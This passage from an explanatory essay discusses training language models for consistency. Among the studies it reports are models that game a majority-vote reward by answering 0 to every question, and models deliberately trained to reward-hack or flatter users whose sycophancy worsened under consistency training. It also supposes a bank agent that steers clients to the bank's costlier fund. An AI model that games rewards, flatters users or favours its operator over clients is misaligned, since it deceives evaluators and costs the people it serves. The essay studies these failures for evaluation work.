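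Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) retested these models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The Gemma 2 9B version trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on actual choices and about a third, which is chance level, for the untrained model. This measure favours the first version because it was trained to copy the program. The models' mistakes are more informative. When the first version disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the program's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the version trained on actual choices.

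Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for the user's preferences in the models' internal activations. They could recover the program's beliefs more accurately from the version that had copied the program, and transferring those beliefs into the other version made it agree with the program more often. But altering the beliefs in the first version only partly changed its recommendations. Training had therefore taught the model more than a list of answers, but the model did not faithfully reproduce the Bayesian calculation. Andrews reports that the gains in Qiu and colleagues' study also extended to new tasks.

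Aguiar and Kashaev trained Chronos-2, a general model for predicting sequences of numbers, on examples that satisfy GARP. They created 50,000 artificial buyers, each with 50 budgets to divide among three goods. For each budget, a program drew a random purchase and kept it if it didn't violate GARP when combined with the buyer's earlier purchases. They used 40,000 of these buyers for training and the rest to check the model's progress.

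They then gave the model the first 35 choices of each of 154 real people and asked it to predict the next ones. Training reduced its average error by 31% for the next choice, and by 17% to 18% over the next 5, 10 or 15. Over the next 10 choices, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. This is a substantial gain, especially since most of these people violated GARP themselves.

But the experiment doesn't show how much GARP contributed. The artificial data also taught the model that purchases must fit a budget and that prices affect quantities, and Aguiar and Kashaev didn't compare these data with data from artificial buyers who violated GARP. Nor did they test whether the trained model's own predictions satisfy GARP. Their result is about forecasting people's choices, so it is only indirect evidence that such training would make the bank's agent choose consistently.

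### When agreement is the only goal

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train models directly for consistency, because ordinary training scores one answer at a time and so can't penalise a contradiction between two. For example, a model shouldn't change its answer to a factual question because the user has expressed an opinion. A developer could ask the question with and without the opinion, and subtract a point if the answers differ. The developer could treat consistency as a strict requirement, add a penalty for inconsistency, or find the nearest consistent set of answers and train the model towards it.

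Andrews's penalties fit this programme, and his theorems show which consistency conditions to impose. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious to say anything useful. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers, or at least limiting how far the model can drift from its original behaviour.

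Experience with a simpler method supports this warning. Developers ask a model the same question many times and reward each answer that matches the most common one, which requires no answer key. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 45% of the time and another wrong answer 25% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 100%, so the model becomes consistent but wrong. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging the model to explore all answers alike can keep the right one from disappearing, but can't move it ahead of a more popular wrong one.

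Some models rewarded for consistency have also learned to give the same answer to different questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward suddenly rose while accuracy on new questions collapsed, because the model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose should be dissolved in water, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a wheel, and received the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

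This kind of failure can be specific to the test's format. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models which had collapsed in this way on mathematics performed about as well as before on programming and general questions, probably because those tests don't ask for a final answer in a box. An evaluator who checked only those subjects could miss the problem.

The method sometimes works, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when training without labels does so. It argues that the effect depends on whether errors in the reward have something in common across a batch of questions. If they don't, wrong majorities on individual questions may do little harm. Agreement is still a poor measure of progress. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster when a model was trained on competition mathematics with majority answers than with true ones, but without a matching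 gain in accuracy.

Andrews's tests are harder to fool than a majority vote because they compare different questions. An agent that answered 0% to everything would fail the Dutch book test. But a consistent agent can still build on an early mistake. Suppose the true chance of a recession is 30%, and an agent asked in separate sessions gives a recession 90% and no recession 70%. If it sees its first answer before giving the second, it may say 10% instead. Compare the three sets of answers, where excess error is the expected Brier penalty beyond that of the true probabilities:

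| | Recession | No recession | Trader's profit | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 90% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Second answer follows the first | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.72 |
| Nearest coherent forecast | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0.18 |

Both corrections remove the trader's profit, but one doubles the error and the other halves it. A developer who rewards only coherence has no way to choose between them.

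A model may be coherent only when it sees all the events together. If the bank trains an agent only on complete sets of events, the agent may therefore learn to coordinate its answers within a prompt without becoming more coherent across a client's separate questions. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the trader's guaranteed profit as a reward for a whole set of answers, which they hope would encourage a model to think about related events even when a user asks about only one.

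### Does consistency make bad aims worse?

Training can make an agent more consistent in a habit nobody wanted. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some engaged in reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Some showed emergent misalignment, giving harmful advice on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Others were sycophantic, for instance agreeing with a user who had miscalculated a greatest common divisor. A fourth group relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

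Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In one, the model wrote three answers to each question and learned from the one it gave the highest probability. In another, it learned to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue in the prompt. Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and had little overall effect on the misleading patterns. But every method usually made sycophancy worse, reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

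One explanation is that consistency training strengthens habits that are already stable and weakens fragile ones. Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes misbehaviour more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad. Their experiments suggest that selection is only part of the explanation, because training the models on their own answers without selecting the best ones accounted for much of the improvement in the fragile cases. None of the seven methods used GARP or Dutch books, so the study's results can't be used to predict the effect of Andrews's penalties, but they do show that developers can't assume consistency training leaves an agent's aims unchanged.

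The bank could face a similar problem. Suppose its agent recommends the bank's own expensive fund 55% of the time and a cheaper equivalent 45% of the time. Training the agent to be consistent could easily lead it to recommend the expensive fund every time. Its consistency score would improve, but clients would pay the higher fee on every recommendation instead of about half.

A consistent bias, however, is easier to find and measure. The evaluator can raise the fee on the bank's fund until the agent switches to the cheaper one. If it always switches when the extra fee reaches 0.8%, she knows how much of the client's money it will sacrifice for the bank. If it switches at a different fee each time, she needs many more questions and might mistake the bias for noise. Pres and colleagues argue more generally that people could audit a consistent model more easily, and that a model which reliably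 explained its own behaviour might be worth some loss of accuracy. Andrews cites follow-up work by Yamin and colleagues that estimates utility functions from models' choices and studies how to steer the models towards goals users specify.

This advantage depends on someone examining the agent's aims and correcting them before clients rely on it, and on the agent behaving the same way outside the test. If the bank trains the agent on all the evaluator's problems, a good score may show only that the agent has learned those problems. The evaluator should therefore keep some problems, with different wording and investments, out of training, and measure the agent's bias towards the bank's funds before and after training.
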